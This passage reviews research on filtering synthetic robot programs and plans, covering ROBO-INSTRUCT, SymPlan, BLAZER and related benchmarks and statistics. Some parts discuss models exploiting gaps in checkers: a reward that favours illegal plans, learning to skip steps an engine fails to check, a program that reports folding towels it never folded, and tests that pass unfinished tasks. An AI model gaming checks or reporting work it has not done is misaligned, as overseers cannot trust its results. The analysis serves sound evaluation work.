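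Hu and colleagues found faults in half of unchecked programs, a far higher rate, but the two rates measure different things. GPT-4 had a description of each jointed object's parts and joints when it proposed a task, and a vision-language model had already filtered out unsuitable objects. The inspectors also judged only whether the steps and rewards looked reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than completing the task. When the researchers trained the simulated robots on 69 tasks, the robots learned the skill in 77% of runs on average. Many of the failures may be due to the learning method.

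GenSim used three automatic tests, and a task could pass each one only if it had passed the one before. The first looked for errors in syntax and format. The second ran the code, which exposed invented objects. The third required a scripted robot to complete the task. Wang, Ling and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three detects a mismatch between the instruction and the behaviour. One task came with instructions such as "place the red cylinder on the red stand", but its code rewarded stacking as many cylinders as possible on the same block, which a scripted robot can do perfectly.

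People had to look for such mismatches by watching videos. Three people judged 30 generated tasks, taking about 12 seconds per task on average, and accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of them. They also judged whether each task was meaningful and interesting, so not every rejection was for a mismatch. The acceptance rates differ so much that they are better evidence of how hard it is to agree on a standard than of GPT-4's error rate.

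The generator's own probabilities aren't an easy way to detect infeasible commands. *QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may give a synthetic code answer a low probability because the task is difficult or because the answer is a hallucination, and you can't tell which from the probability alone.

### How training passes the faults on

Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever tokens the examples contain. Take one decision: before fetching a bed sheet, a program either checks that there is one or goes straight to `pick`. Let q be the share of training examples with the check, and p the probability that the trained model gives to writing it. The average loss at this point is

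−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. The model therefore learns to include the check as often as the data does. If it always writes the likelier continuation, it includes the check every time when q is above 1/2 and never when q is below 1/2.

Random faults in the training examples do less harm than systematic ones if the model always writes the most likely continuation. Suppose half of the examples go wrong at a given point, in ten equally common ways. The correct continuation then appears in 50% of examples and each error in only 5%, so the model gets it right. If the faulty half all leave out the same check, the correct and faulty continuations are equally likely, and with a few more faulty examples the model would always leave out the check. This calculation is idealised, since a real model also draws on its earlier training and on similar situations.

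Most tokens in a faulty program are correct, so a model can still learn from it. But *FGIT* (2025), a method for training code models, starts from the observation that standard fine-tuning gives critical tokens no more weight than the others. If a program lacks a check for a towel, only a line or two is affected, and the model still gets full credit for the rest.

The results for the RoboEval robot are consistent with this. Before fine-tuning, about 38% of CodeLlama's programs stopped with an execution error on the benchmark, and 39% succeeded. After training on unchecked pairs, 21% stopped with an error and 53% succeeded (both success rates are for slightly randomised output). The gain came from fewer execution errors. Programs that ran to the end but did the wrong thing became, if anything, slightly more common, with their share, found by subtraction, rising from roughly 22% to 26%.

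A robot can also learn a systematic fault from a minority of its examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained a robot arm on 130 human demonstrations of moving a cup. In 30 of them, the person released the cup at the wrong point and it toppled. The arm learned this behaviour from the full set, but succeeded in all 20 trials after the researchers retrained it without the 30. The faulty demonstrations were 23% of the data, so the arm would have released the cup correctly if it had simply followed the majority. Perhaps they were the majority in some situations, or the majority argument about choosing words applies poorly to producing continuous motion. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded random errors that average to zero, which they think are better corrected by further training on good demonstrations.

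Failures can be useful if the training method treats them as failures, but unchecked synthetic pairs have no labels marking which ones fail. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that mixing failed and successful demonstrations can destabilise learning, though it reports better performance after selecting failures that complement the successes.

Wang, Ling and colleagues left open how much mismatched instructions harm a trained robot. They suspected the harm would appear only when one model learns several tasks, since a robot with a single task can ignore its instruction. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, using LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They gave 30% of the demonstrations the wrong instruction, leaving the motions unchanged, and compared models trained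 with and without the examples their detector flagged.

| Test | Success without filtering | Success with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object, instruction changed to name another object | 15.0% | 30.9% |

Only the first and last of these differences are clearly larger than the variation between training runs. In the ordinary version of LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of the scene reveals which object to pick up, so a model can succeed without using the instruction, and the wrong labels don't visibly hurt its performance. In the other version, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. There, the model trained on unfiltered data grasped the familiar object in 40.3% of attempts and the requested one in 28.3%. With filtered data, these figures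 were 14.3% and 41.4%.

Discarding a demonstration because its instruction is wrong also discards a good motion. On a real robot, discarding mislabelled demonstrations raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while correcting their instructions raised it to 90.0%. Each figure comes from 80 trials, too few to be sure that discarding alone helped.

Each of these robot experiments compares a cleaned set with a set containing a single share of faulty examples. No published robot experiment appears to have varied that share. The closest evidence is from general language tasks. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. Performance recovered consistently once at least half of the examples were correct. In coding, it improved more gradually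 as the correct share rose.

The paper is less clear about the effect of small amounts of bad data. According to its abstract, 10–25% incorrect examples "dramatically degrade" performance, but according to its results section, the effect of the same amount is insignificant. The paper also includes no fine-tuning run on entirely correct data, since the point plotted at 100% is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the incorrect examples and how much from fine-tuning itself.

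The threshold of one half may not apply to a small robot model. GPT-4o already answered 96% of the coding questions acceptably before training, so bad examples could lower its performance much more than good ones could raise it. CodeLlama started far lower on RoboEval and had to learn the names and behavior of eight unfamiliar functions. The coding errors in Ouyang and colleagues' data were also obvious, whereas a program that omits the step of putting down a toy in the living room can look correct even to a careful reader.

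## Checking commands against preconditions in a symbolic simulator

A missing `place` is easy to overlook when reading a program, but a simulator that runs the program and tracks the gripper will detect it. RoboEval already has such a simulator. For each benchmark task, Hu and colleagues described several versions of the building, listing the rooms, the objects, which objects the robot can lift, and where people are and how they answer questions.

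Nobody has written such lists for the many objects and places in the training pairs, and a simulator with one fixed building would reject a correct program because that building had no "key". ROBO-INSTRUCT avoids this by adding things to the building when the program first mentions them. The idea comes from angelic execution, a technique for checking software that calls incompletely defined functions.

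### A building that grows as the program runs

A developer first writes rules for each skill: the types of thing it takes, its preconditions and its effects. Everything a program names becomes an entity with a type, such as object or location, and a state, such as being in the kitchen. Each time the program calls a skill, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. If a name in the call is new, create an entity of the type the skill takes. `is_in_room("apple")` makes "apple" an object.
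2. If the name is already in use, compare the types, and reject the program if they differ.
3. Compare the skill's preconditions with the stored facts, and reject the program if one of them is false.
4. Update the facts and return an answer to the program.

In ROBO-INSTRUCT's simulator, a fact can be true, false or undefined. The simulator builds on STRIPS, a 1971 planning method in which any unlisted fact is false. That rule would make every object absent from an invented building, so ROBO-INSTRUCT leaves unlisted facts undefined. When a program checks for an object whose presence is undefined, the simulator chooses true or false at random and stores the result, so checking the same room again gives the same answer.

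Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks for a pen and, if there is one, has the robot take it to the office. The program mistakenly tries to pick up a pen even if there isn't one. At the start, the only stored fact is the robot's location. The call to `is_in_room("pen")` randomly sets whether a pen is there. If it is, `pick` fills the gripper, and whether the room contains a pen becomes undefined again because there may have been a second one. The robot then goes to the office and puts the pen down. If there is no pen, `pick` contradicts the stored fact that the pen is absent, and the program fails.

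One run could easily take the harmless branch, so the simulator runs each program 100 times and accepts it only if every run finishes. After a rejection, the generator writes a new program for the same instruction. It gets up to three further attempts, and if all of them fail, the instruction is dropped.

Many of the faults that the simulator exposes are ordinary Python errors. One program calls `get_people_in_room`, a function that the generator made up. Another treats the yes-or-no result of `is_in_room` as a list. Other programs break the robot's rules, for example by having it go to the "item storage room" and then try to pick up the room, or by having it ask Jack a question after finding that he is out.

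### The toy program, step by step

The toy-collecting program that ROBO-INSTRUCT rejected is a little simpler than the version shown earlier. It goes to every room in the building and picks up a toy without looking for one first. Suppose the list of rooms starts with the nursery, the study and the hall, and the first check for a toy in the living room returns false.

| Step | Toy in the living room | Gripper |
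|---|---|---|
| Pick up a toy in the nursery | undefined | full |
| Look for a toy in the living room | false | full |
| Place the toy | true | empty |
| Pick up a toy in the study | true | full |
| Look for a toy in the living room, find one, skip `place` | true | full |
| Try to pick up a toy in the hall | true | error: already holding a toy |

If the first look returns true, the robot never puts down the nursery toy, and the program stops earlier, in the study. Every run fails by the third room, so one run is enough to reject the program.

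The earlier version, which picks up a toy only where it sees one, fails less often. If each look has an even chance of finding a toy, the living room starts with one half the time, and an error then occurs if at least two of the three rooms have toys (probability 1/2). If the living room starts without one, an error requires toys in all three rooms (probability 1/8). The program therefore fails in 5/16 of runs, and 100 runs would almost certainly reveal the error.

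### Objects that the program never looks for

The stapler example is harder to settle. A program sends the robot to the print room and calls `pick("stapler")` without looking for a stapler, so the stapler's presence is undefined when `pick` requires it to be true.

Hu and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of this situation. In their main pseudocode, the simulator tests preconditions only for names it has already encountered. For a new name, it creates a state to suit the call, either at random, as with `is_in_room`, or in a fixed way, as with `go_to("kitchen")`, which puts the robot in the kitchen. If `pick` works like `go_to`, the simulator adds the stapler because the program calls `pick`. In their appendix, however, the simulator gives a random value to any undefined fact that a skill needs. The stapler would then be missing in about half of the runs, and the program would have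 almost no chance of passing all 100.

The rest of the paper makes sense only if the stapler counts as present. Three of the six seed programs pick up an object without checking for it, and a fourth only asks a person whether there are boxes, which doesn't set any fact about boxes. If the simulator used random values, it would reject these four programs, even though the generator is meant to imitate them. It would also stop the toy program in the first room half of the time and report that there is no toy. Hu and colleagues instead place the program's fault in the third room and report an error about a full gripper.

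So the simulator very probably detects an absent object only when the program has looked for it, found nothing and reached for it anyway. A program that never looks for the object will pass. The seed programs have this flaw, and checking programs in the simulator doesn't remove it from the training data. This may partly explain why the trained model's program for the Jason request never checks for a chair.

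### What 100 runs can miss

Some faults appear only after an unusual series of answers. If a fault needs k independent checks with even odds all to come out one particular way, a single run exposes it with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and 100 runs all miss it with probability

(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰.

One of Hu and colleagues' extra test requests shows how k can grow. The robot visits seven rooms with one dollar and offers it to anyone it finds. Whoever it asks can take the money or double it for the next person. Imagine a program that, after the last room, refers to the latest reply. If all seven rooms are empty, nobody has replied and Python stops with an error. Here k is 7, and the program has a 46% chance of passing all 100 runs. (The trained model and GPT-4 both got this request right.)

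| k | Chance that one run exposes the fault | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Chance that at least one of four such programs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 4% | 16% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 46% | 91% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows a side effect of retrying. If the generator makes the same rare mistake in the first program and all three replacements, the mistake has up to four chances to get through.

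More runs would help, and symbolic runs take little compute. For k = 10, about 3,070 runs would reduce the chance of a miss to 5%. But rare combinations are probably a minor problem for this robot, because most of its programs are short and the published examples of faults need only one or two particular answers to trigger them. The missing check for a stapler matters more, because no number of runs will reveal it.

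### Fitting the instruction to the program

A program can pass every run and still not follow its instruction. To fix such mismatches, ROBO-INSTRUCT keeps the program and changes the instruction. A language model lists the skills in the program with their effects, describes step by step what the program does, and uses this to write a new instruction. In a second prompt, the model compares both instructions with the program and chooses the one that fits better.

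In one example, the instruction tells the robot to ask in each room whether there is a key, but the program looks for the key with `is_in_room`. Rewriting the instruction to say "check" instead of "ask" makes the pair correct. For the program that responds to "Fold the towels" by announcing that the towels are folded, an accurate instruction would be "Say that the towels are folded". That pair would be of little use, but it wouldn't train the robot to report work it hasn't done.

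The rewritten instruction is likely to spell out more than a person would when talking to a robot, because the model is prompted to write a specific and clear instruction based on a list of steps. The only check on the rewritten instruction is the model's own comparison.

### Results on RoboEval

Without any retries, about 51% of the generator's programs contained errors. With ten retries, about 15% of the instructions still had no valid program. If every attempt had the same 51% chance of failing, only 0.51¹¹, or about 0.06%, of instructions would still lack a valid program after eleven attempts, so the failures must be concentrated in certain instructions. The training set used a limit of three retries, which means that between 15% and 51% of instructions were dropped.

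Dropping the pairs that failed the check did not make the data noticeably narrower. The 5,000 checked pairs mention 928 objects and 1,025 places, compared with 1,060 and 956 in the unchecked set. Hu and colleagues also found that both sets resemble the RoboEval tasks to about the same degree, so the filter does not seem to work by favouring pairs that resemble the test tasks.

They then trained CodeLlama on five versions of the data. The first row of the table shows the model before this training. "Unsolvable instructions removed" means that the training set keeps only instructions for which the generator produced at least one valid program, although the program paired with an instruction may still be invalid.

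| Training data | Success, most likely output | Success, slightly randomised output | Invalid programs | Ran but did the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00% | 39.31% | 38.31% | 22.4% |
| Self-Instruct, unchecked | 55.00% | 52.69% | 20.94% | 26.4% |
| Unsolvable instructions removed | 60.00% | 57.62% | 23.38% | 19.0% |
| Unsolvable removed, programs verified | 63.75% | 63.88% | 14.13% | 22.0% |
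| Unsolvable removed, instructions rewritten | 58.75% | 59.81% | 23.44% | 16.8% |
| All steps (ROBO-INSTRUCT) | 68.75% | 66.00% | 17.07% | 16.9% |

The last column, the share of programs that run but do the wrong thing, is 100% minus the randomised success rate and the invalid rate. These programs also count as failures, which explains why the model with the fewest invalid programs doesn't have the highest success rate. Verification mainly reduces execution errors, from 23.4% to 14.1%, while the share of programs that run but do the wrong thing rises slightly. Adding rewritten instructions lowers that share from 22.0% to 16.9%, which more than offsets a small rise in execution errors.

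Removing the unsolvable instructions alone raised success by 5 points, even though many of the programs were still faulty. Any program paired with an impossible instruction is wrong, so the model can't learn anything correct from the pair.

### Why clean data still leaves errors

The filter removed or replaced half of the programs in the training data, leaving none that failed a check. Training on the filtered data only slightly reduced the share of the model's programs that stopped with an error, from 20.9% with unchecked data to 17.1%.

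The missing checks for absent objects are probably part of the reason. A RoboEval building has a fixed list of objects, so a program that picks up a stapler without looking for it can pass the training filter and then fail the benchmark.

The filter also changes which tasks the model learns from. It removes instructions that the generator could not solve in four attempts, including some that are possible but complicated, so the model sees fewer examples of the tasks where it most needs them. Hu and colleagues mention this bias as a limitation of their method.

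A correct example doesn't contain the rule that makes it correct. A small model has to infer from thousands of programs that the gripper can hold only one object at a time, then apply that rule when it writes a new loop. It will sometimes get this wrong, however good its data is. Hu and colleagues don't break the remaining errors down by cause, so it is unclear how much further better filtering could reduce them.

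### Four models and 80 requests

The same data helped three other models too. All the scores below are for the most likely output.

| Model | Untrained | Self-Instruct | Evol-Instruct | ROBO-INSTRUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7B | 40.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 68.75% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 42.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 66.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 55.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 68.75% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 51.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% |

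On average, models trained on ROBO-INSTRUCT's data scored 19.9 points higher than the base models and 9.7 points higher than models trained on unchecked Self-Instruct pairs. The weaker base models gained most, and after training on ROBO-INSTRUCT's data all four models scored within 4 points of each other. This could mean that the data limits how high models of this size can score, even if they start out better.

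The Llama 3 result is striking because a model from the same family generated the training pairs. In the first version of the paper, the generator scored 48.75% on RoboEval, 20 points below the CodeLlama model trained on its checked output. Some of that gap comes from training on the eight functions, since CodeLlama reached 55% even when trained on unchecked pairs. The rest must come from selecting and rewriting the pairs.

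RoboEval has only 80 requests, each worth 1.25 points, so small differences between these scores are unreliable. For a true success rate near 69%, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 80), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because Hu and colleagues wrote only 16 tasks and worded each five ways, and a model that misunderstands a task will often fail several of its wordings. If all five wordings always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be almost 12 points.

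Comparing two models on the same requests is somewhat more precise. ROBO-INSTRUCT's CodeLlama fulfilled 11 more requests than the CodeLlama trained on unchecked pairs. If it fulfilled 11 requests that the other model failed, and failed none that the other fulfilled, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time. If it gained 20 requests and lost 9, the probability would be about 6%. The improvement also appeared in all four models, so it is very likely real, although the models share training data and a test.

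The separate effect of rewriting is much less certain. With rewriting, the verified version succeeded on four more requests, and even if it gained those four and lost none, a difference that large would happen by chance one time in eight. Hu and colleagues also chose the temperature for rewriting by comparing the scores of the resulting models, which slightly favours the full method. When output was slightly randomised, rewriting added only 2 points.

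For comparison, GPT-4 scored 83.75% and GPT-4.5 scored 88.75%. The trained CodeLlama handled one more request correctly than a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so the two are practically tied, although the DeepSeek model is more than four times as large.

### SymPlan: checking the goal as well

ROBO-INSTRUCT's simulator checks whether a program runs, but it has no statement of what the program should achieve. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from tasks that come with a stated goal. Their system, SymPlan, uses specifications written in BDDL, a language from BEHAVIOR-1K, which is a benchmark of 1,000 household activities. Each specification lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end, such as a camera being attached to a tripod.

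SymPlan's engine applies the plan's actions one at a time to the starting facts, which takes milliseconds. If an action's precondition is false, the engine records an error and continues. For example, if the plan puts a candle into a gift basket without first opening the basket, the engine records an error but may still count the candle as inside.

The engine therefore reports two kinds of success. A plan gets an Engine-Pass if all the goal facts are true at the end, even if some steps were illegal. A Strict-Pass also requires every step to be legal. On 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, an untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got an Engine-Pass in 87% of episodes but a Strict-Pass in only 72%. Which steps are legal also depends on the robot. For example, grasping two candles in a row is legal only if the robot has two arms.

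Checking plans against a stated goal catches many that run but do the wrong thing, provided the goal matches the request. Sometimes it doesn't, even in data that people prepared. For a BEHAVIOR task about hiding Easter eggs, the instruction in Shi and colleagues' example is to put all three eggs next to a single tree, but the official goal requires one of them to be beside a patch of scrub. A plan that follows the instruction would fail the check.

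To make training data, Shi and colleagues had a larger model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, write several plans for each task. They kept the shortest plan that earned a Strict-Pass and left out tasks for which no plan did. This is another use of rejection sampling. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the plans they kept.

### Rewarding legal plans

They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes plans, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. For each request, the model wrote eight plans and the engine scored them with

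R = −0.5 + 2.5g − e + 0.5c,

where g is the share of goal facts achieved, e is 1 if the plan has any illegal step and otherwise 0, and c is 1 if the plan achieves the whole goal and otherwise 0. (Smaller terms for format and length come on top.)

If the goal is to put four candles in a closed basket, a plan that opens the basket and puts in all four scores −0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. A plan that never opens the basket but still gets credit for all four candles scores 1.5. A plan that opens the basket and puts in three candles has g = 0.75 and scores 1.375. Putting four candles through a closed lid therefore scores slightly higher than placing three properly. A plan with ten illegal steps also loses no more than a plan with one. Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid the opposite problem, a model that avoids illegal steps by attempting less of the task.

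The illegal steps nearly disappeared. The table shows both scores on the test tasks. Shi and colleagues call the larger set BEHAVIOR-1000.

| Model | BEHAVIOR-1000, Strict-Pass | BEHAVIOR-1000, Engine-Pass | BEHAVIOR-100, Strict-Pass | BEHAVIOR-100, Engine-Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B (the generator) | 92.8% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.3% | 83.0% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
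| After training on filtered plans | 92.3% | 95.9% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| With a reward for short answers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| With more room for hard tasks | 97.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

Training on filtered plans accounts for 15 of the 20 points gained on BEHAVIOR-1000. The filter's share of those 15 points is unknown, because Shi and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered plans from the same generator, but it is probably small. Gemma 4 gets about 93% of the test tasks right at the first attempt. If it did as well on the training tasks, the filter had only about 7% of first answers to correct, and most of the 15 points would come from copying a much better planner. ROBO-INSTRUCT's generator was wrong half the time, so its filter had far more errors to correct.

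Reinforcement learning added 3.9 points on BEHAVIOR-1000, almost all of it by making plans legal. The share of plans that reached the goal rose by 0.3 points, while the share that reached it with an illegal step fell from 3.6% to zero. The model already had most of the necessary ability before this stage. With ten plans per task, at least one earned a Strict-Pass in 99% of episodes, but all ten did in only 76%.

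Over the last two rows of the table, the average answer falls from 999 tokens to 207, which would make a robot's wait much shorter. The accompanying rise from 96.2% to 97.3% amounts to about two episodes and could easily be due to chance.

### One engine for training and grading

The 97.3% comes from 97 tasks, each tried with a one-armed and a two-armed robot. People wrote 48 of the task definitions, and GPT-4o produced the other 49 by moving or replacing objects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93.8% on these tasks, the highest of the general models that Shi and colleagues tested. On BEHAVIOR-100, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 97.5% and 97.0%, ahead of every version of the small model. All of these models predate GPT-6.

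The same engine selected the training plans, computed the rewards and graded the tests. If its rules lack a precondition, the trained model can learn to skip the step that satisfies it without lowering its test score. GPT-5.4 was not trained against the engine and could not learn its gaps, so the comparison favours the small model. The 97.3% is good evidence that the small model has learned the engine's rules. Running the finished plans in BEHAVIOR-1K's physics simulator would have been a more independent test, even though that simulator is too slow to use throughout training.

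ROBO-INSTRUCT has a milder form of the problem. Hu and colleagues matched their checker's rules to the functions in RoboEval, but the benchmark uses its own fixed buildings and also tests whether the program does the task. A program can therefore pass the training checker and still fail the benchmark. About a third of the trained model's programs failed RoboEval.

Gaps in SymPlan's rules are quite possible, because software proposed some of them. The original engine had 14 actions, too few for the goals in the larger benchmark. Shi and colleagues added 20 more using an automatic procedure with a language model as reviewer. A new action had to make some uncovered goal reachable without conflicting with the existing rules, but it did not have to be something a robot can do in one step. For example, `repair` sets an object's "broken" fact to false, and `make` turns an object from unreal to real.

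### What the stored facts leave out

A developer can add rules for other limits as long as the program contains the necessary numbers. Hu and colleagues sketch a rule for a digital assistant that would reject a program if it booked two classes' office hours for 9:30 to 10:30 and 10:00 to 11:00. The overlap is easy to find because the times are in the program. A weight limit for `pick("table")` is harder to check because the program doesn't give the table's weight. If the simulator chose weights at random, as it chooses whether a pen is present, it would produce some tables the robot can lift and some staplers it can't.

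The symbolic simulator does not model geometry, so `go_to` succeeds even if a closed door blocks the way, and `pick` succeeds even if the mug is behind the toaster. Catching these faults requires a physics simulator.

Symbolic simulators also assume that the robot sees and hears perfectly. On the real RoboEval robot, `is_in_room` relies on a vision-language model, which can overlook a towel or mistake a pillowcase for one. In the simulator, `is_in_room` always returns the correct answer, and a person who is asked a question always chooses one of the options. SymPlan's planner likewise receives a complete and correct list of the objects and their starting facts. Shi and colleagues tried to produce such specifications from 50 videos of BEHAVIOR tasks. All 50 loaded in the engine, but a language model acting as a checker accepted only 37. They consider it an open problem to do this reliably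 and in real time from a robot's own cameras.

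## Checking commands in a physics simulator, and what carries over to a real robot

A symbolic simulator records only that a mug behind the toaster is in the kitchen. A physics simulator also stores the shape, size and position of the mug and the toaster, and the angle of every joint in the robot's arm. It advances time in steps of a few milliseconds, and at each step it finds which bodies touch, computes the forces between them and moves everything accordingly. The toaster moves or the arm stops if they collide, and the mug stays on the counter if the fingers close beside it.

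Checking commands in a physics simulator takes more preparation than checking them against a list of preconditions. Someone has to supply a 3D model, a mass and a friction value for every object, and a controller for the robot. Each task also needs a test of success based on positions, such as whether the block's centre lies inside the target area. A simulator run can take seconds or minutes, whereas SymPlan's engine takes milliseconds.

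The procedure is again rejection sampling. The software places the objects at random, the generator writes commands for that scene, and the simulator runs them. An example stays in the dataset only if its end state passes a test.

### Gripper commands for nine tasks

Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *BLAZER*, used this procedure for a simulated arm. Their generator, Llama-3.3-70B, received the request and the exact position, rotation and dimensions of each object. It then wrote a complete program of gripper positions, and a motion planner worked out the joint movements. A program for moving a 4-centimetre block might look like this, with positions in metres and the table top at a height of 0.752:

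```
execute_trajectory([0.20, 0.10, 0.87], 0.0)    # above the block
execute_trajectory([0.20, 0.10, 0.77], 0.0)    # at its centre
close_gripper("block")
execute_trajectory([0.20, 0.10, 0.87], 0.0)
execute_trajectory([0.35, -0.20, 0.87], 0.0)   # above the target
execute_trajectory([0.35, -0.20, 0.79], 0.0)
open_gripper()
```

The release height has to account for how far the block extends below the fingers. If the block were 12 centimetres tall and the fingers held its centre, lowering them to the same height would press the block 2 centimetres into the table. A symbolic simulator would accept both the `pick` and the `place` as legal in either case.

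Das and colleagues collected 2,000 successful programs for each of nine tasks from RLBench, a simulated benchmark, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all 18,000. If the generator succeeded as often during collection as in the later test, it needed about 25,700 runs. The table shows success rates over 100 new scenes per task, with exact object positions.

| Task | What the test requires | 8B, untrained | 70B (the generator) | 8B, trained |
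|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball in hoop | the ball passes through the hoop | 53% | 70% | 95% |
| Close jar | the lid is on top of the jar | 16% | 99% | 88% |
| Empty container | all the objects are in the other container | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| Insert in peg | the ring is on the peg | 15% | 86% | 97% |
| Meat off grill | the meat is in the designated area | 16% | 66% | 76% |
| Open bottle | the cap is off | 57% | 93% | 98% |
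| Put block | the block is in the target area | 60% | 93% | 98% |
| Rubbish in bin | the rubbish is in the bin | 10% | 97% | 95% |
| Stack blocks | the right number of blocks are stacked | 0% | 49% | 63% |
| Average | | 25.3% | 77.0% | 83.2% |

The trained model scored 6.2 points higher than the generator, a difference too large to attribute to chance over 900 scenes. A 3-billion-parameter model did as well as the 8-billion-parameter one, scoring 84.9%, while a 1-billion-parameter model scored 63.5%.

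### How a student can pass its teacher

Selection changes what the student copies. Suppose the generator has several ways of doing a task, and uses way i with probability wᵢ and success rate sᵢ. Its overall success rate is m = Σ wᵢsᵢ. Among the successful programs, way i has a share of wᵢsᵢ/m. A student that reproduces those shares succeeds at the rate

Σ wᵢsᵢ² / m = m + v/m,

where v is the variance of the success rates across the different ways.

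For example, suppose half of the generator's programs release the ball high above the hoop, which works in 90% of scenes, and half release it lower, which works in 30%. The generator then succeeds 60% of the time. Of its successful programs, 75% use the high release, so a student that reproduces these proportions succeeds in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of scenes. A student that always writes the most likely program would always use the high release and succeed in 90%.

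Filtering doesn't help if all the generator's approaches are equally good, and it can't add an approach that the generator never uses. In Close Jar, the generator failed in only one of 100 scenes, so the filter had almost nothing to remove, and the smaller student model copied the generator imperfectly. In Empty Container, the student failed as often as the generator, perhaps because the generator had no better approach for the filter to select. This explanation is untested, since Das and colleagues report no student trained on unfiltered programs.

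More examples of the same kind soon stop helping much. With 500 examples per task, the student reached 72.2%, below the generator. Doubling the number from 2,000 to 4,000 added only 0.5 points.

Imitation works less well when the model has to react to what happens. In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 393 successful runs by GPT-6 Astra in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. An episode can take up to 200 model calls, and after a mistake the model may be in a situation that no successful run contains. Its success rate rose only from 20.0% to 31.2%. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised it to 44.0%, using about 2,400 practice episodes if all the planned ones ran. The share of calls that repeated an earlier one fell from about 10% to under 3%. In scenes with varied lighting and clutter, however, the trained model reached only 38.0%,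 while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with similar tools and no such training, reached 69.2%.

### BLAZER on a real arm

A real robot has no list of exact object positions. Das and colleagues replaced the list with three cameras and a chain of existing vision models that find each object, outline it and estimate its position, size and a suitable grasp. They then tested each model ten times on each of nine tasks. The trained model succeeded in 43 of 90 trials, or 47.8%. The paper reports 33.3% for the generator, but its counts for the individual tasks add up to 31 of 90, or 34.4%. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 12 or more successes would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

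Three of the nine tasks resemble ones in the training data: stacking blocks, putting a block on a target and putting rubbish in a bin. On these, the trained model succeeded in 14 of 30 real trials, against an average of 85% in simulation with exact positions. If planning was no harder on the real table, planning errors account for about 15 percentage points of the failure rate. Seeing and moving would then have gone right in only about 55% of the trials with a sound plan. With 30 trials, the true figure for seeing and moving could easily be 35% or 75%.

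The other six tasks support the view that planning was not the main obstacle. They were new to the model, and it succeeded in 29 of 60 trials, practically the same rate as on the familiar ones. If it had mostly struggled to plan, unfamiliar tasks should have gone worse, unless they happened to be simpler. (Das and colleagues write that their model beat the generator on five of these six. By their own counts it won four, tied one and lost one.)

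Another test kept the simulated physics but replaced exact positions with estimates from the vision models. The trained model's lead over the generator grew from 6 points to 15, so errors in the estimated positions hurt the generator's programs more, possibly because programs with little clearance fail more often even with exact positions, and selection had already removed many of them. The data doesn't show whether failures on the real arm came from wrong position estimates or slipping grasps.

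Liu, Li and colleagues' *Guava* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,268 simulated runs by GPT-5.4. The trained model succeeded in 87.1% of simulated trials and 90.0% of 90 real ones, close behind GPT-5.4's 90.4% and 93.3%. Guava's tasks differ from BLAZER's, and its simulated tasks differ from its real ones, but two features of its design help explain why it transferred better. Its tools estimate positions from images in simulation too, so the simulated score already includes vision errors. The model also sees the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas BLAZER writes the whole program in advance. When a real gripper closed without grasping anything, for example, Guava's model opened it and tried again.

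The student's training data included 714 runs in which the researchers made a grasp miss, displaced an object or caused some other mishap. They kept these runs only if GPT-5.4 recovered. A student trained on the same total number of runs, but without mishaps, did about as well on familiar tasks but scored 77.1% on new ones, compared with 90.8% for the student trained with mishaps.

### End states that pass by accident

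Das and colleagues' test for closing a jar, as they describe it, would pass a lid resting loosely on top. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for similar defects in the tests for 142 tasks from three benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the code of its test and proposed states in which the test might misjudge whether the instruction had been carried out. It then built these states in the simulator and ran the original test. After a check of the rendered images, 61 defects remained, in 49 tasks. Forty of them let an unfinished task pass, and the other 21 caused a finished task to fail.

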